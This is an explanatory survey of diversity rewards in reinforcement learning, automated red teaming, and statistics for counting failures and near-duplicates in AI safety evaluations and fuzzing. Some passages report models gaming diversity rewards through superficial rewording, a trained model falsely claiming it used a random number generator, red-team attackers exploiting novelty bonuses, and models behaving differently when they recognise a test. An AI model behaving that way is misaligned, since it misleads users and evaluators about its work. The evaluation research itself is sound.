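With a 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts from 60.0% to 70.2%. Rewording a failed approach does not help solve a problem, so this gain is good evidence that the model tried more approaches that worked.

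Adding the quality and diversity scores instead of multiplying them made little difference, giving 5.23 different answers instead of 5.49. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, as is usual, had a larger effect, and DARLING then produced only 3.35 different answers. When all the responses to a prompt have similar rewards, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies tiny differences that may be errors in the reward model.

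The printed examples suggest that models can also find superficial differences under a class-based reward. When a user asked for one online shop to buy a leather wallet from, with no reasoning, the original 70-billion-parameter model recommended Amazon four times. After DARLING training, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with an unwanted explanation. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they gave different reasons, but a user who only wanted the name of a shop would count them as the same.

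In another example, the user asked for a number between 1 and 100. The original model picked 53 all four times. The trained model picked 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three answers it said it had used a secure random number generator or a similar algorithm. These claims were false, because the model was only writing text. The examples do not show whether the diversity reward or the quality reward encouraged the false claims, but the claims passed a quality reward that scored the whole response.

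### Giving more weight to rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, describe a related method called Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a larger judge model reads them all and groups them by strategy. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that use the quadratic formula go in the same group even if one shows more steps, while a solution that factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 goes in a different group.

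The method first computes the ordinary GRPO advantage from correctness, then divides it by a power of the group's size:

advantage = (1 / f^α) × (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

Here f is the number of attempts that use the same strategy, and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is ordinary GRPO. Suppose that five attempts solve the equation with the formula, one solves it by factoring, and two guess and get it wrong:

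| Strategy | Ordinary advantage of each attempt | Advantage with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula (five correct) | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Factoring (one correct) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Guessing (two wrong) | −1.73 | −0.87 |

With α = 1, the five attempts that use the formula have a combined advantage of 0.58, the same as the single attempt at factoring. Producing more copies of a correct solution therefore no longer increases its strategy's total advantage. The weight never exceeds 1, so the method favors rare strategies by reducing the advantages of common ones.

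The same weights apply to mistakes. If the model had guessed only once and been wrong, that attempt would have received its full negative advantage, while wrong attempts that used a common strategy would have had theirs reduced. A promising but unfamiliar strategy may fail the first few times a model tries it, and the formula discourages it more strongly than a familiar strategy that fails. The formula also has no effect on problems that the model solves on every attempt, because all the ordinary advantages are zero, whereas DARLING would still favor the rarer solutions.

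Hu and colleagues tested the method on math, physics and medical diagnosis. They reported the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, and averaged this share over every k up to a maximum to give each model a single score. With a maximum of 64, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 0.160 on problems from AIME, a US math competition. The same model scored 0.116 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.131 before any reinforcement learning. In medicine, the three scores were almost equal, at 0.564, 0.560 and 0.555.

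A newer 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with the strategy-based weights than with two other methods that keep a model's choice of tokens varied. On difficult math questions, it scored 0.217 with the strategy-based weights and 0.201 and 0.205 with the other two. In physics, the scores were 0.365, 0.361 and 0.354.

A more direct test measured how many known human solutions the model could find. The researchers collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, merged those that relied on the same idea, and checked which ideas appeared among the model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model found more ideas than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem it found all five known ideas, while the original found two. This is good evidence that the extra variety included real differences in method. It does not show how much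 the strategy weights contributed, because the researchers compared the trained model with the original rather than with one that had received ordinary reinforcement learning.

The two class-based methods draw the boundaries between classes in different places. DARLING's math classifier was trained on labels that count solutions as different if they share a general approach but differ in a crucial intermediate step. The judge for Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning ignores differences in intermediate steps and separates only completely distinct strategies. Finer classes make it easier for a model to reach a new one, so they reward trying alternatives more steadily but also leave more trivial differences to exploit. With coarser classes, a model may rarely find a second class at all. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can group solutions wrongly, especially when strategies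 overlap. The judge also compares only attempts at the same problem, so a model could use the same unusual trick on every problem and still receive full weight.

### SetPO: a reward without classes

A third method avoids having to draw boundaries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, a different team from the one behind DARLING, use the embedding similarities directly. For each response, they calculate m, its average similarity to the rest of the group. The group's diversity is the average of −ln(1 + m), which is higher when the responses are less similar. Each response then gets a credit for what it adds:

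credit = diversity of the whole group − diversity of the group without this response

Training adds a multiple of this credit to the ordinary advantage. The researchers proved that making a response more similar to any other response always lowers its credit.

Suppose that five of six answers are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the sixth is unrelated. SetPO gives the sixth a credit of 0.19 and each paraphrase a credit of −0.04. If the model rewords one paraphrase so that its similarity to the other paraphrases falls to 0.7, its credit rises to −0.01. The gain is small, but it comes without any change in meaning. In DARLING, the same rewording would earn nothing unless the classifier wrongly counted the answer as different. But because SetPO's credit changes gradually, it can reward progress toward a new approach before a classifier would put the response in a new class.

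SetPO also adds its credit whether or not the answer is correct, so an unusual wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than a common one. The reverse happens under Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning. SetPO's approach encourages the model to keep trying unfamiliar approaches, but too large a weight on the credit could make unusual wrong answers more common.

For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, adding SetPO to GRPO raised average accuracy on six sets of math problems from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to two stronger methods raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers also tested a smaller model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The number of puzzles for which the model found at least two different correct answers rose from 351 to 415, and the average number of different answers to those puzzles rose from 2.3 to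 3.5. How meaningful these increases are again depends on the partition, since 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are different texts but the same solution.

These results do not show which of the three methods is best, because the papers use different models, training problems and tests, and do not compare the methods with one another. SetPO is the simplest to run, since it needs only an embedding model, while the other two need a trained classifier or a large judge model.

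### Rewards for automated red teaming

In automated red teaming, developers train one model, the attacker, to write test prompts that make another model misbehave. If the reward depends only on success, the attacker may find one weakness and use it repeatedly. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much this happens. The attacker, a model with 14 billion parameters, received 24 updates over 12 rounds. After each round, a smaller model, the defender, learned from the successful attacks. The trained attacker then wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests not seen in training, and Tava tested the prompts on the original defender.

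The main measure was the average embedding distance between prompts for the same request, as a share of the distance before training. To keep failed outputs from counting as variety, Tava included only prompts of 20 to 1,499 characters that did not begin with a refusal. The results of three runs were:

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt, before and after | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
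| Share of original distance kept | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Share kept, comparing prompts of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Near-duplicates, before and after | 4.5%, 21.2% | 3.0%, 19.2% | 0.0%, 13.0% |

Longer prompts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. The attacker's prompts became longer in every run, although Tava had adjusted the training formula to remove a known bias toward long outputs. Comparing prompts of similar length shows that length accounts for part of the lost diversity but probably not all of it.

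In two runs, diversity first rose, to as much as 166% of its original level, and then fell. A developer who checked only after the first few updates would have concluded that training made the attacker more varied. Tava decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, so the loss of diversity may look slightly more certain than it is. All three runs also used the same 26 requests.

The usual remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty as well as success. Tava cites earlier methods that add a novelty objective, search for attacks that are both varied and effective, or reward differences from past attempts. The effect of such a reward depends on how it defines a new attack.

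If the bonus is based on word overlap, the attacker can earn it by rewording a prompt that already works, and the developer then gets many successful tests of the same weakness. Simple rewording earns less if the bonus is based on embedding distance, but Tava's measurements suggest that an attacker could still raise its score somewhat just by writing shorter prompts. Before training, the average distance was about 0.25 between the shortest prompts and 0.20 between the longest. The attacker could also add unrelated material, as the model trained on GSM8K did, provided that the prompts still succeeded.

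A third option is to sort successful tests by the kind of harm they expose, such as privacy violations or fraud, and give a smaller reward for each additional success in the same category. Suppose an attacker has 90 successes in privacy and ten in fraud. If the developer divides the reward for each success by the number in its category, a success in fraud gets nine times the reward of one in privacy. Rewording a test brings no extra reward, because the test stays in the same category.

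But this reward also ignores real differences within a category. Two tests may expose private information through unrelated faults in the defender, and a developer would want to fix both. Dividing each category by type of weakness would help, but someone has to define the types. The attacker can also exploit mistakes in the labels, for example by mentioning fraud in a test about privacy. The developer can reduce this risk by labeling the defender's harmful response instead of the attacker's prompt, since the response shows what harm occurred.

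Tava's runs also show that measuring an attacker's diversity by embedding distance or by classes can give different results. By the end of training, the first and third runs had kept nearly the same share of their original embedding distance. But when Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven broad types, one type made up 79% of the successes in the first run, while no type made up more than 32% in the third.

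## Counting failures and test cases in safety evaluations

A safety evaluation can count test cases, failures, or the distinct faults that caused those failures. People often quote one of these counts as if it were another, and near-duplicates can inflate all three.

Suppose testers run 1,000 test cases, each asking the assistant to tidy a folder, and count 200 failures in which it deletes a file without asking. The developers trace these failures to two faults: the assistant treats any file with "old" in its name as rubbish, and it ignores the permission settings on shared folders. The testers could double the number of test cases by repeating every request with "please" added, and they could raise the number of failures by repeating requests they know will go wrong. The number of faults is harder to inflate, but somebody has to decide which failures have the same cause. If the testers assumed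 a separate fault behind each of the twenty delete commands, they would report twenty faults.

Duplicate test cases can make a failure rate look more precise than it is, and they can also change the rate itself. Suppose the assistant fails 10 of 100 unrelated requests. The failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 percentage points either way. If the testers run four copies of every request and the assistant responds to each copy in the same way, the rate is still 10%. But the usual formula now gives an interval of only about 3 points either way, because it treats the 400 results as independent. If the testers instead add 100 copies of one failing request to the original 100, the failure rate rises to 55%.

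### Crashes and bugs in software testing

Software testers faced this problem earlier. Fuzzing means running a program many times on unexpected inputs to find its bugs. In *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) use "test case" for each input and "bug oracle" for the mechanism that judges each run. The simplest oracle checks only whether the program crashed, so it can count failures but not identify which have the same cause. A fuzzer can produce thousands of crashes in a day, and researchers have used shortcuts to sort them.

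One shortcut is to compare the routes the program took through its code. AFL, a popular fuzzer, counts a crash as unique if its route includes a step that no earlier crash included, or lacks a step that all earlier crashes included. But several routes can lead to the same bug. If a program checks whether its input starts with "a", takes a different branch in each case, and then runs the same broken function, AFL counts two unique crashes.

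Another shortcut, the stack hash, compares the functions that were active when the program crashed, usually the latest three to five. Suppose a faulty function called "format" damages some text and passes it to "prepare", which passes it to "output", where the program crashes. Two other parts of the program use "format". Comparing the latest three functions correctly gives one bug, but comparing five gives two because it includes the different parts that used "format". If a second faulty function also passes damaged text to "prepare", comparing the latest two functions merges two different bugs.

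Klees, Ruef and colleagues (*Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, 2018) measured how far these shortcuts miscount. They ran AFL and a newer version, AFLFast, on a program called cxxfilt and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique under AFL's rule. Programmers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 versions of the program and ran every input on each. If the same fix stopped two inputs from crashing the program, they counted those inputs as one bug. They read each fix to check that it repaired only one thing, and split one large update into five fixes. Nine fixes stopped all but about 100 of the inputs from crashing the program.

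Stack hashes did better but still gave 595 different values for the nine bugs, 66 times too many. They also merged bugs, since about 16% of the hashes appeared with more than one bug. Four of the nine bugs show how uneven the errors were:

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
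| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A tester who relied on stack hashes would have counted bug B hundreds of times, wasting developers' time. The same tester could have missed bug G completely and left it unrepaired, because both of its hashes also belonged to other bugs and its two inputs would have looked like duplicates of those bugs.

The comparison between the two fuzzers also depended on what was counted. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in ten billion times if the tools were equally good. It found only slightly more bugs per run, a difference that would arise by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. Every run found the same three bugs, which together caused 98% of the crashing inputs, so most of AFLFast's extra crashes came from bugs that AFL had also found. Klees and colleagues studied only one program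 this way and leave open whether others would show the same pattern.

Some researchers now use test programs whose bugs they already know. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) presents such a benchmark for firmware, the software that runs directly on a device's hardware. The benchmark has 61 programs and 313 bug oracles, each describing the exact conditions that identify one bug. After a fuzzer finishes, the benchmark replays its inputs and records which bugs they reached and which they triggered. The count therefore doesn't depend on what the crashes look like, but it omits any bug that nobody has described.

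Duong and colleagues found that the older shortcuts are even less reliable for firmware. A hardware signal can interrupt the program at slightly different moments, so the same bug leaves different lists of active functions. In one program, two separate bugs damage the same piece of memory and cause a crash at the same place, so they look like one bug. Measuring how much code a fuzzer reaches can also be misleading. In a thermostat program, more than 35% of the code one fuzzer reached was accessible only because the fuzzer had exploited a bug.

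AI developers rarely have anything as precise as the nine fixes. They could retrain a model to stop one failure and check which others disappear, but retraining changes much of the model's behavior at once, so a failure might disappear for an unrelated reason. Klees and colleagues had to guard against this even though each fix changed only a few lines of code.

### Effective sample size

Testers can correct for test cases that give overlapping evidence even without knowing the faults. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial language models on dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. One part of the test has 200 questions that measure how harmful a model's answers are. *FUSE* compared the text of every pair and found 38 redundant questions, leaving 162. All the near-duplicates came from one source, whose 66 questions formed 28 groups, the largest with 12 questions.

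The width of a confidence interval is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent results. Jin and colleagues therefore say that an interval calculated as if all 200 questions were independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

The right factor depends on how similarly a model answers the near-duplicates. Suppose each result has variance v, and results i and j have correlation R_ij, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. The variance of the average is then

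v × (sum of R_ij over all pairs i, j) / n²

where the sum includes each result paired with itself. The average of N independent results has variance v/N. Setting these equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would make the average equally precise:

N = n² / (sum of R_ij)

If the model always gave the same result for every question in a group, each group would add the square of its size to the sum. The sum for the 200 questions would be 486, so N would be 40,000/486, or 82, and the interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56 instead of 1.11. If near-duplicates gave unrelated results, N would be 200 and the interval would need no correction. For fully correlated duplicates, 162 is correct if the average weights each group equally, so that the group of 12 counts no more than a single question.

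Jin and colleagues also calculated averages of this kind. They say that duplication should not shift an average in expectation, but it did shift some of theirs. Claude Opus 4.5 refused or returned no text for 23.0% of the 200 questions, and giving each group of near-duplicates equal weight raised this to 28.4%. Both figures correspond to 46 questions, first out of 200 questions and then out of 162 groups, so the model must have answered every question that had a near-duplicate. Equal weighting barely changed the ranking of the 12 models by expected harm (rank correlation 0.99).

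Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, apply a weighted version of the formula to successful attacks. Their report, from the research group FAR.AI, compares a model with ten successes that are minor variations of one technique and a model with ten that are really different. They assemble each test prompt from a list of components and define the similarity of two prompts as

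R_ij = (number of components in both) / (number of components in either)

after removing any component that every prompt in the test contains. The effective number is then

N = (sum of w_i)² / (sum of w_i w_j R_ij over all pairs)

The weight w_i reflects how likely prompt i is to pass the test for reliable success, so prompts that clearly fail get a weight of zero.

Suppose ten prompts succeed and have equal weights. Each has four components. Three appear in all ten successes but not in the failed prompts, and the fourth is unique to that prompt. Any two successes share three of their five distinct components, so their similarity is 0.6. The sum is 10 + 90 × 0.6, or 64, so N is 100/64, or about 1.6. If the ten prompts had no components in common, N would be 10. Dividing each weight by the total weight turns the formula into 1 divided by the average similarity, which is the Leinster-Cobbold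 diversity measure of order 2.

The result depends on how finely the testers divide the components. If they split each of the three shared components into two, any two prompts would share six components out of eight, and N would fall to 1.3 although the prompts had not changed. The formula also compares the prompts' components, not the faults they reveal. Two prompts that share no components may still succeed because of the same fault, just as one bug in cxxfilt produced 362 different stack hashes.

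### Coverage of harm categories

To show that a test is broad, evaluators often list categories of harm and report how many the test includes. One test case is enough to mark a category as covered, however varied the category is. For example, a single request to tidy a folder can cover the category of destroying a user's data, even if the evaluators never tried backups, shared drives or email, where the assistant could fail for other reasons. The Good-Turing estimator could indicate how much of the category they missed, but only if they drew their test cases at random and grouped the results.

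The choice of categories also largely determines the coverage score. Jin and colleagues sorted their test material into 18 classes of chemical and biological capability. The 200 questions about harm fall into 11 of these classes, so they cover 61%. If the only classes were "biology" and "chemistry", the same questions would cover 100%.

Those questions are also unevenly spread, with 135 of the 200 in two classes. The Hill number of order 1 is about 5.8, so the questions are about as varied as if they were split evenly among six classes. The class for chemical warfare agents has three questions. *FUSE* partly fills these gaps with a separate set of conversations covering 17 of the 18 classes, but those conversations test whether a model resists pressure, not how harmful its answers are.

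A coverage score measures only listed categories, so failing to test an unlisted one cannot lower it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81% tested only for known risks the designers had defined in advance. Only 34% stated which risks they left out.

Averaging over categories raises a further problem, because equal weights treat every kind of request as equally common. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating how often a failure would occur in use:

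estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hate and toxicity requests. Hate and toxicity requests were almost three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. The formula therefore gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 69 per million for hate and toxicity, a sixfold difference that cannot be seen from the refusal rates alone.

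This calculation treats every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure and ignores how much harm each failure does. A category that makes up one request in a million would hardly affect the total, even if a single failure could kill many people. Frequency weights help estimate how often users will meet a problem, but they are a poor guide to which categories need the most tests.

### What a clean result can prove

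Evaluators often report that a model produced no harmful outputs. A test can miss a harm with probability p just as a small sample can miss a rare answer, with a chance of (1 − p)^n over n independent tests. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this calculation to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model had no failures on the full set, that would show that its failure rate is probably below 0.57%, or about one in 174. For a class with only three questions, such as the one for chemical warfare agents, having no failures would show only that the rate is probably below 63%.

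If a model fails 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 299 independent prompts to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the failure rate is ten times lower, the evaluator needs about ten times as many prompts.

Kaur also measures how much a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change someone's mind. If an evaluator is deciding whether a model's failure rate is 1% or half that, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies them by only 1.3. A single failure in 520 prompts would then be stronger evidence than a clean result, because it changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 in favor of the higher rate. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower is half that, and above that point the clean result is stronger. Evaluators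 can therefore learn very little about rare failures from clean results, although they can learn a lot about common ones.

All these figures assume independent prompts. If the 520 prompts were ten wordings each of 52 requests, and the model always treated the wordings alike, there would be only 52 independent tests and the upper bound would be 5.6%. For weaker correlations, Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

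effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With ten prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size falls from 520 to 274. The formula works best if the groups are about the same size. For the *FUSE* questions it gives 162 even at full correlation, when the effective sample size of the plain average is 82, because it does not allow for the few large groups.

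What counts as one test is not always obvious. In one evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 2, the model gave five responses to each of 328 prompts, and the company reported harmful responses in four cases. Kaur points out that these figures give a failure rate per prompt (1.2%) but not per response. The rate per response matters more to users, because they receive responses, but the published numbers aren't enough to calculate it.

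When an expert sends a model a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one test. A single campaign can still be strong evidence. If the expert's method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. But if the method succeeds against 85% of safe models instead, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models proves little unless evaluators also know how often the method succeeds against safe ones. To measure its success against unsafe models, they need to try it on a model they already know is unsafe. Even then, they may overestimate the method if the model under test recognizes the evaluation and behaves differently.

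A test that finds no failures also does not establish a limit on the rate of harm in actual use, unless the test prompts represent what users will send. A model could fail mainly on requests that users often make but the test almost never includes. Kaur compared two benchmarks to 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But these queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

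### Ratings that ignore copied prompts

Redundant prompts can also change which model appears best. Many leaderboards compare two models' answers to the same prompt and summarize the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to predicted odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model.

Suppose model A always writes better code and model B always writes better letters. With one prompt of each kind, their ratings are equal. If someone adds eight near-copies of the coding prompt, A wins nine comparisons out of ten and its rating is 382 points higher than B's, though neither model has changed.

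Independence of clones, the criterion from voting theory, concerns copied candidates. Copied prompts correspond to extra voters, and an election is supposed to count every vote. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses game theory, treating an evaluation as a game with three players. Two players each choose a model and try to win the comparison, while the third chooses a prompt and does better when the prompt separates the two models. At an equilibrium, each player chooses among its options with set probabilities, and no player could gain by changing only its own. The ratings depend on how well each model does at the equilibrium rather than on its average over all prompts. A copied prompt gives the third player no new option, so adding one need not change the result.

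But a game can have many equilibria, and the usual way of picking one again favors options that have copies, because it starts from the choice with the highest entropy. As with an entropy bonus, adding copies of an option raises its total probability. Liu and colleagues replaced ordinary entropy with a version that accounts for similarity, so that an option and its copies together get only the probability the option would get alone. Two prompts count as copies if they give the same result for every pair of models, even if their texts have nothing in common.

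Liu and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts and 17 models, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the models, and they added redundant copies of prompts on which it did badly. After 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even after 500. When they chose the equilibrium with ordinary entropy instead of their new entropy measure, the copies did affect the ranking. The guarantee applies only to exact copies, but they report that near-duplicates change the ranking gradually.

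Redundant prompts can also influence how developers improve their models. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues repeatedly added whichever new model got the highest rating. Under Elo, the models specialized increasingly in the skills that the prompts tested most often, while under the equilibrium ratings they improved across a wider range of skills.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose one equilibrium. Their rating for a model is the average change in a player's payoff if that player switched to the model while the others kept to the equilibrium:

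rating of m = average of [payoff with m − payoff at the equilibrium]

The rating is never positive, since nobody can gain by leaving an equilibrium. To calculate the ratings, the method finds the probabilities that make the largest of these changes as small as possible, fixes that value, and repeats this for the remaining choices. Several equilibria may satisfy these conditions, but they all give the same ratings.

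Copying a prompt or a model doesn't change the possible values of the ratings. An equilibrium has to satisfy one condition for each switch a player could make, and a copy only repeats an existing condition, so it excludes nothing new. A copy also lets a player divide a probability between it and the original, but this doesn't change any payoff.

Marris and colleagues tried deviation ratings on LiveBench, which compares language models on 18 tasks. Elo and plain averages gave almost identical ratings. Deviation ratings put four models in a tie for first place, because each was better than the others at something. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was strong at writing code and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarizing.

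Ratings that are unaffected by copied prompts lose information when the repetition reflects what users want. If nine out of ten users want help with code, the Elo rating may better predict which model will satisfy them. In a safety evaluation, rewarding prompts that separate models can also hide a common weakness. If all the leading models give the same dangerous answer to a request, that request doesn't separate them, so the player choosing prompts has little reason to pick it and it has little effect on the ratings.

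## How to decide that two outputs are the same

Merging near-duplicates requires a criterion for which outputs count as the same. Software can compare outputs by their wording, meaning or effects, and each kind of comparison fails in some cases. The table lists nine criteria, roughly from finest to coarsest, for an assistant that handles a user's files, payments and questions.

| Criterion | Two outputs are the same if | A case it gets wrong |
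|---|---|---|
| Identical text | every character matches | Two delete commands count as two actions because one has an extra space |
| Normalized text | they match apart from formatting | "Delete the file" and "Remove the file" count as two pieces of advice |
| Shared template | they nearly match once placeholders replace names, addresses and numbers | Payments to a supplier and to a thief count as one action |
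| Embedding similarity | their embeddings are closer than a threshold | "Delete the file" and "Do not delete the file" may count as one |
| Two-way entailment | each implies the other | "Delete it" and "Delete it, since you have a backup" count as two |
| Functional equivalence | a user who has seen one would gain little from the other | Two stories with the same plot count as one, although one names a real person as the murderer |
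| Same strategy | they take the same general approach | A sound proof and a proof with a fatal slip count as one |
| Same effect | they leave the world in the same state | Deleting a file with permission and deleting it without count as one |
| Same cause | the same fault produced them | Deleting a shopping list and deleting a will count as one |

The order is only rough, because a coarser criterion doesn't always merge everything that a finer one merges. For example, entailment separates the two contradictory instructions that embeddings may merge. Even requiring identical text can be too coarse, since a command that empties the current folder is harmless in one folder and disastrous in another.

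### Matching the text

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and with a good function, different texts almost never do. Software can find exact duplicates by computing one code per text and looking for repeated codes, which takes little compute even for billions of texts.

In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used hashing as the first of three levels. They gathered malicious "skills" from 11 public sources. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user installs to give an AI agent a new ability.

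| Level | Distinct skills | Reduction at this step |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 8,414 | – |
| Identical text | 7,562 | 852 |
| Normalized text | 7,539 | 23 |
| Shared template | 4,588 | 2,951 |

Normalization merged so few outputs because it changed only details such as line endings, trailing spaces and blank lines. A looser rule would merge more. When Tan and colleagues removed repeated conversations from their data, they also ignored capitalization. That is reasonable for chat but risky for commands, because on many computers "Old.txt" and "old.txt" are different files.

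For the template level, Wang and colleagues replaced names, web addresses, email addresses, file paths and long numbers with placeholders, but kept the words that describe behavior, such as reading a file or sending data. They then scored pairs of skills on a weighted average of five kinds of overlap and linked the pairs that scored at least 0.68. Twenty-six template families each contained skills from two sources that had no skill text in common, even after normalization. Those families held 42% of one source's skills and 63% of the other's, so a count of distinct texts would have wrongly made the two sources look independent.

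These families were meant to keep variants of one skill from appearing in both the training and test data of a detector. *SEDD* (2025), a paper on faster deduplication, warns that such overlap can inflate test scores. Here it inflated them only slightly. The best detector scored 0.932 out of 1 on a random split and 0.916 when no family was split between training and test data. It scored 0.665 when the test skills came from sources absent from the training data. Most of that drop must have come from something the templates did not capture, such as each source's writing style or its standard for calling a skill benign. The standards differ enough that 34 texts were labeled malicious by one source and benign by another.

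Hashing whole texts misses long documents that differ by a sentence. The standard tool for these is MinHash. It breaks each text into short overlapping sequences of words, computes a code for every sequence and keeps the smallest code. The chance that two texts share their smallest code equals s, the number of sequences they have in common divided by the number found in either. The software repeats this with many hash functions, sorts the codes into bands, and compares two texts only if they agree on an entire band. With 20 bands of five codes each,

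chance of comparing two texts = 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

The probability that the software compares two texts is 99.96% if their overlap is 0.8 and about 5% if it is 0.3, so the software skips most of the unnecessary comparisons.

### Matching the meaning

SemDeDup (Abbas et al., 2023) applies the same idea to meaning. It computes an embedding for each item, clusters the embeddings, compares pairs only within each cluster, and keeps one item from each set of near-duplicates. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes its use on training videos, with 10,000 clusters. The developers kept the highest-resolution copy from each set and removed about 30% of the data.

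Clustering saves time because only items in the same cluster are compared. Ten million items form about 50 trillion pairs, but if they fall evenly into 10,000 clusters, only about 5 billion pairs share a cluster. However, near-duplicates in different clusters are missed. Newer tools search for close neighbours directly. One of them, SemHash, processed 1.8 million text records in 83 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

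Unlike an embedding model, a classifier trained on human labels has information about which differences matter to the person merging outputs. Zhang and colleagues proposed labelling answers by functional equivalence, under which two answers differ if and only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. Measures of word overlap diverged from their labels. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the same labels for DARLING agreed with people on 78% of the test pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, which had only a written description of the task, did worse.

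Some developers instead ask a language model to sort a whole set of answers at once. To check their judge, Tan and colleagues had two people group the same 100 sets of ten answers. They used the adjusted Rand index to measure agreement, based on whether two groupings both put a pair of answers together or both keep it apart. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance. The judge agreed with the two people only slightly less than they agreed with each other, scoring 0.76 with one and 0.79 with the other, compared with 0.84 between the two people.

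Other checks give similar results. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts agreed on a score for each of 100 lists of five answers, based on how the answers grouped by meaning. The judge gave the same score for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people agreed with each other on 91.6% of all judgments, and the judge agreed with them on 89.9%. However, people agreed much less about diversity than about quality. No classifier can agree with people about whether two outputs are the same much more often than people agree with each other.

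Judges need a lot of computation, which limits their use. Testing every pair for two-way entailment takes 90 questions for ten answers and 999,000 for 1,000 answers. Grouping a set in one call takes far less computation but works only for sets that the judge can read at once. Many developers therefore start with filters that need less computation. For example, *NexForge* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) generated practice tasks for AI agents. It removed exact duplicates from its task scenarios, then used embeddings to discard scenarios too similar to earlier ones. It used a language model only to merge near-duplicate categories of task.

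### One changed step

Methods for deciding whether two outputs are the same can agree on ordinary outputs and still differ greatly. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with AI-written explanations of unexpected laboratory findings. Each explanation was a causal chain that began with a molecular event, such as a drug blocking a receptor, and ended with the finding. The paper compared three ways of deciding whether two explanations proposed the same mechanism: weighted word overlap, embeddings, and a language model with written instructions. On pairs of unedited explanations, the three methods agreed with each other 85% to 89% of the time.

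The researchers then edited explanations in controlled ways. When they changed only the wording, or swapped a biological term for a synonym, all three methods correctly called every pair the same. They also tried replacing a single step of the chain:

| Method | Called different after a new first step | Called different after a new middle step |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings | 8% | 0% |
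| Judge without criteria | 38% | – |
| Judge with written criteria | 83% | 13% |
| Judge with criteria, step by step | 96% | 21% |

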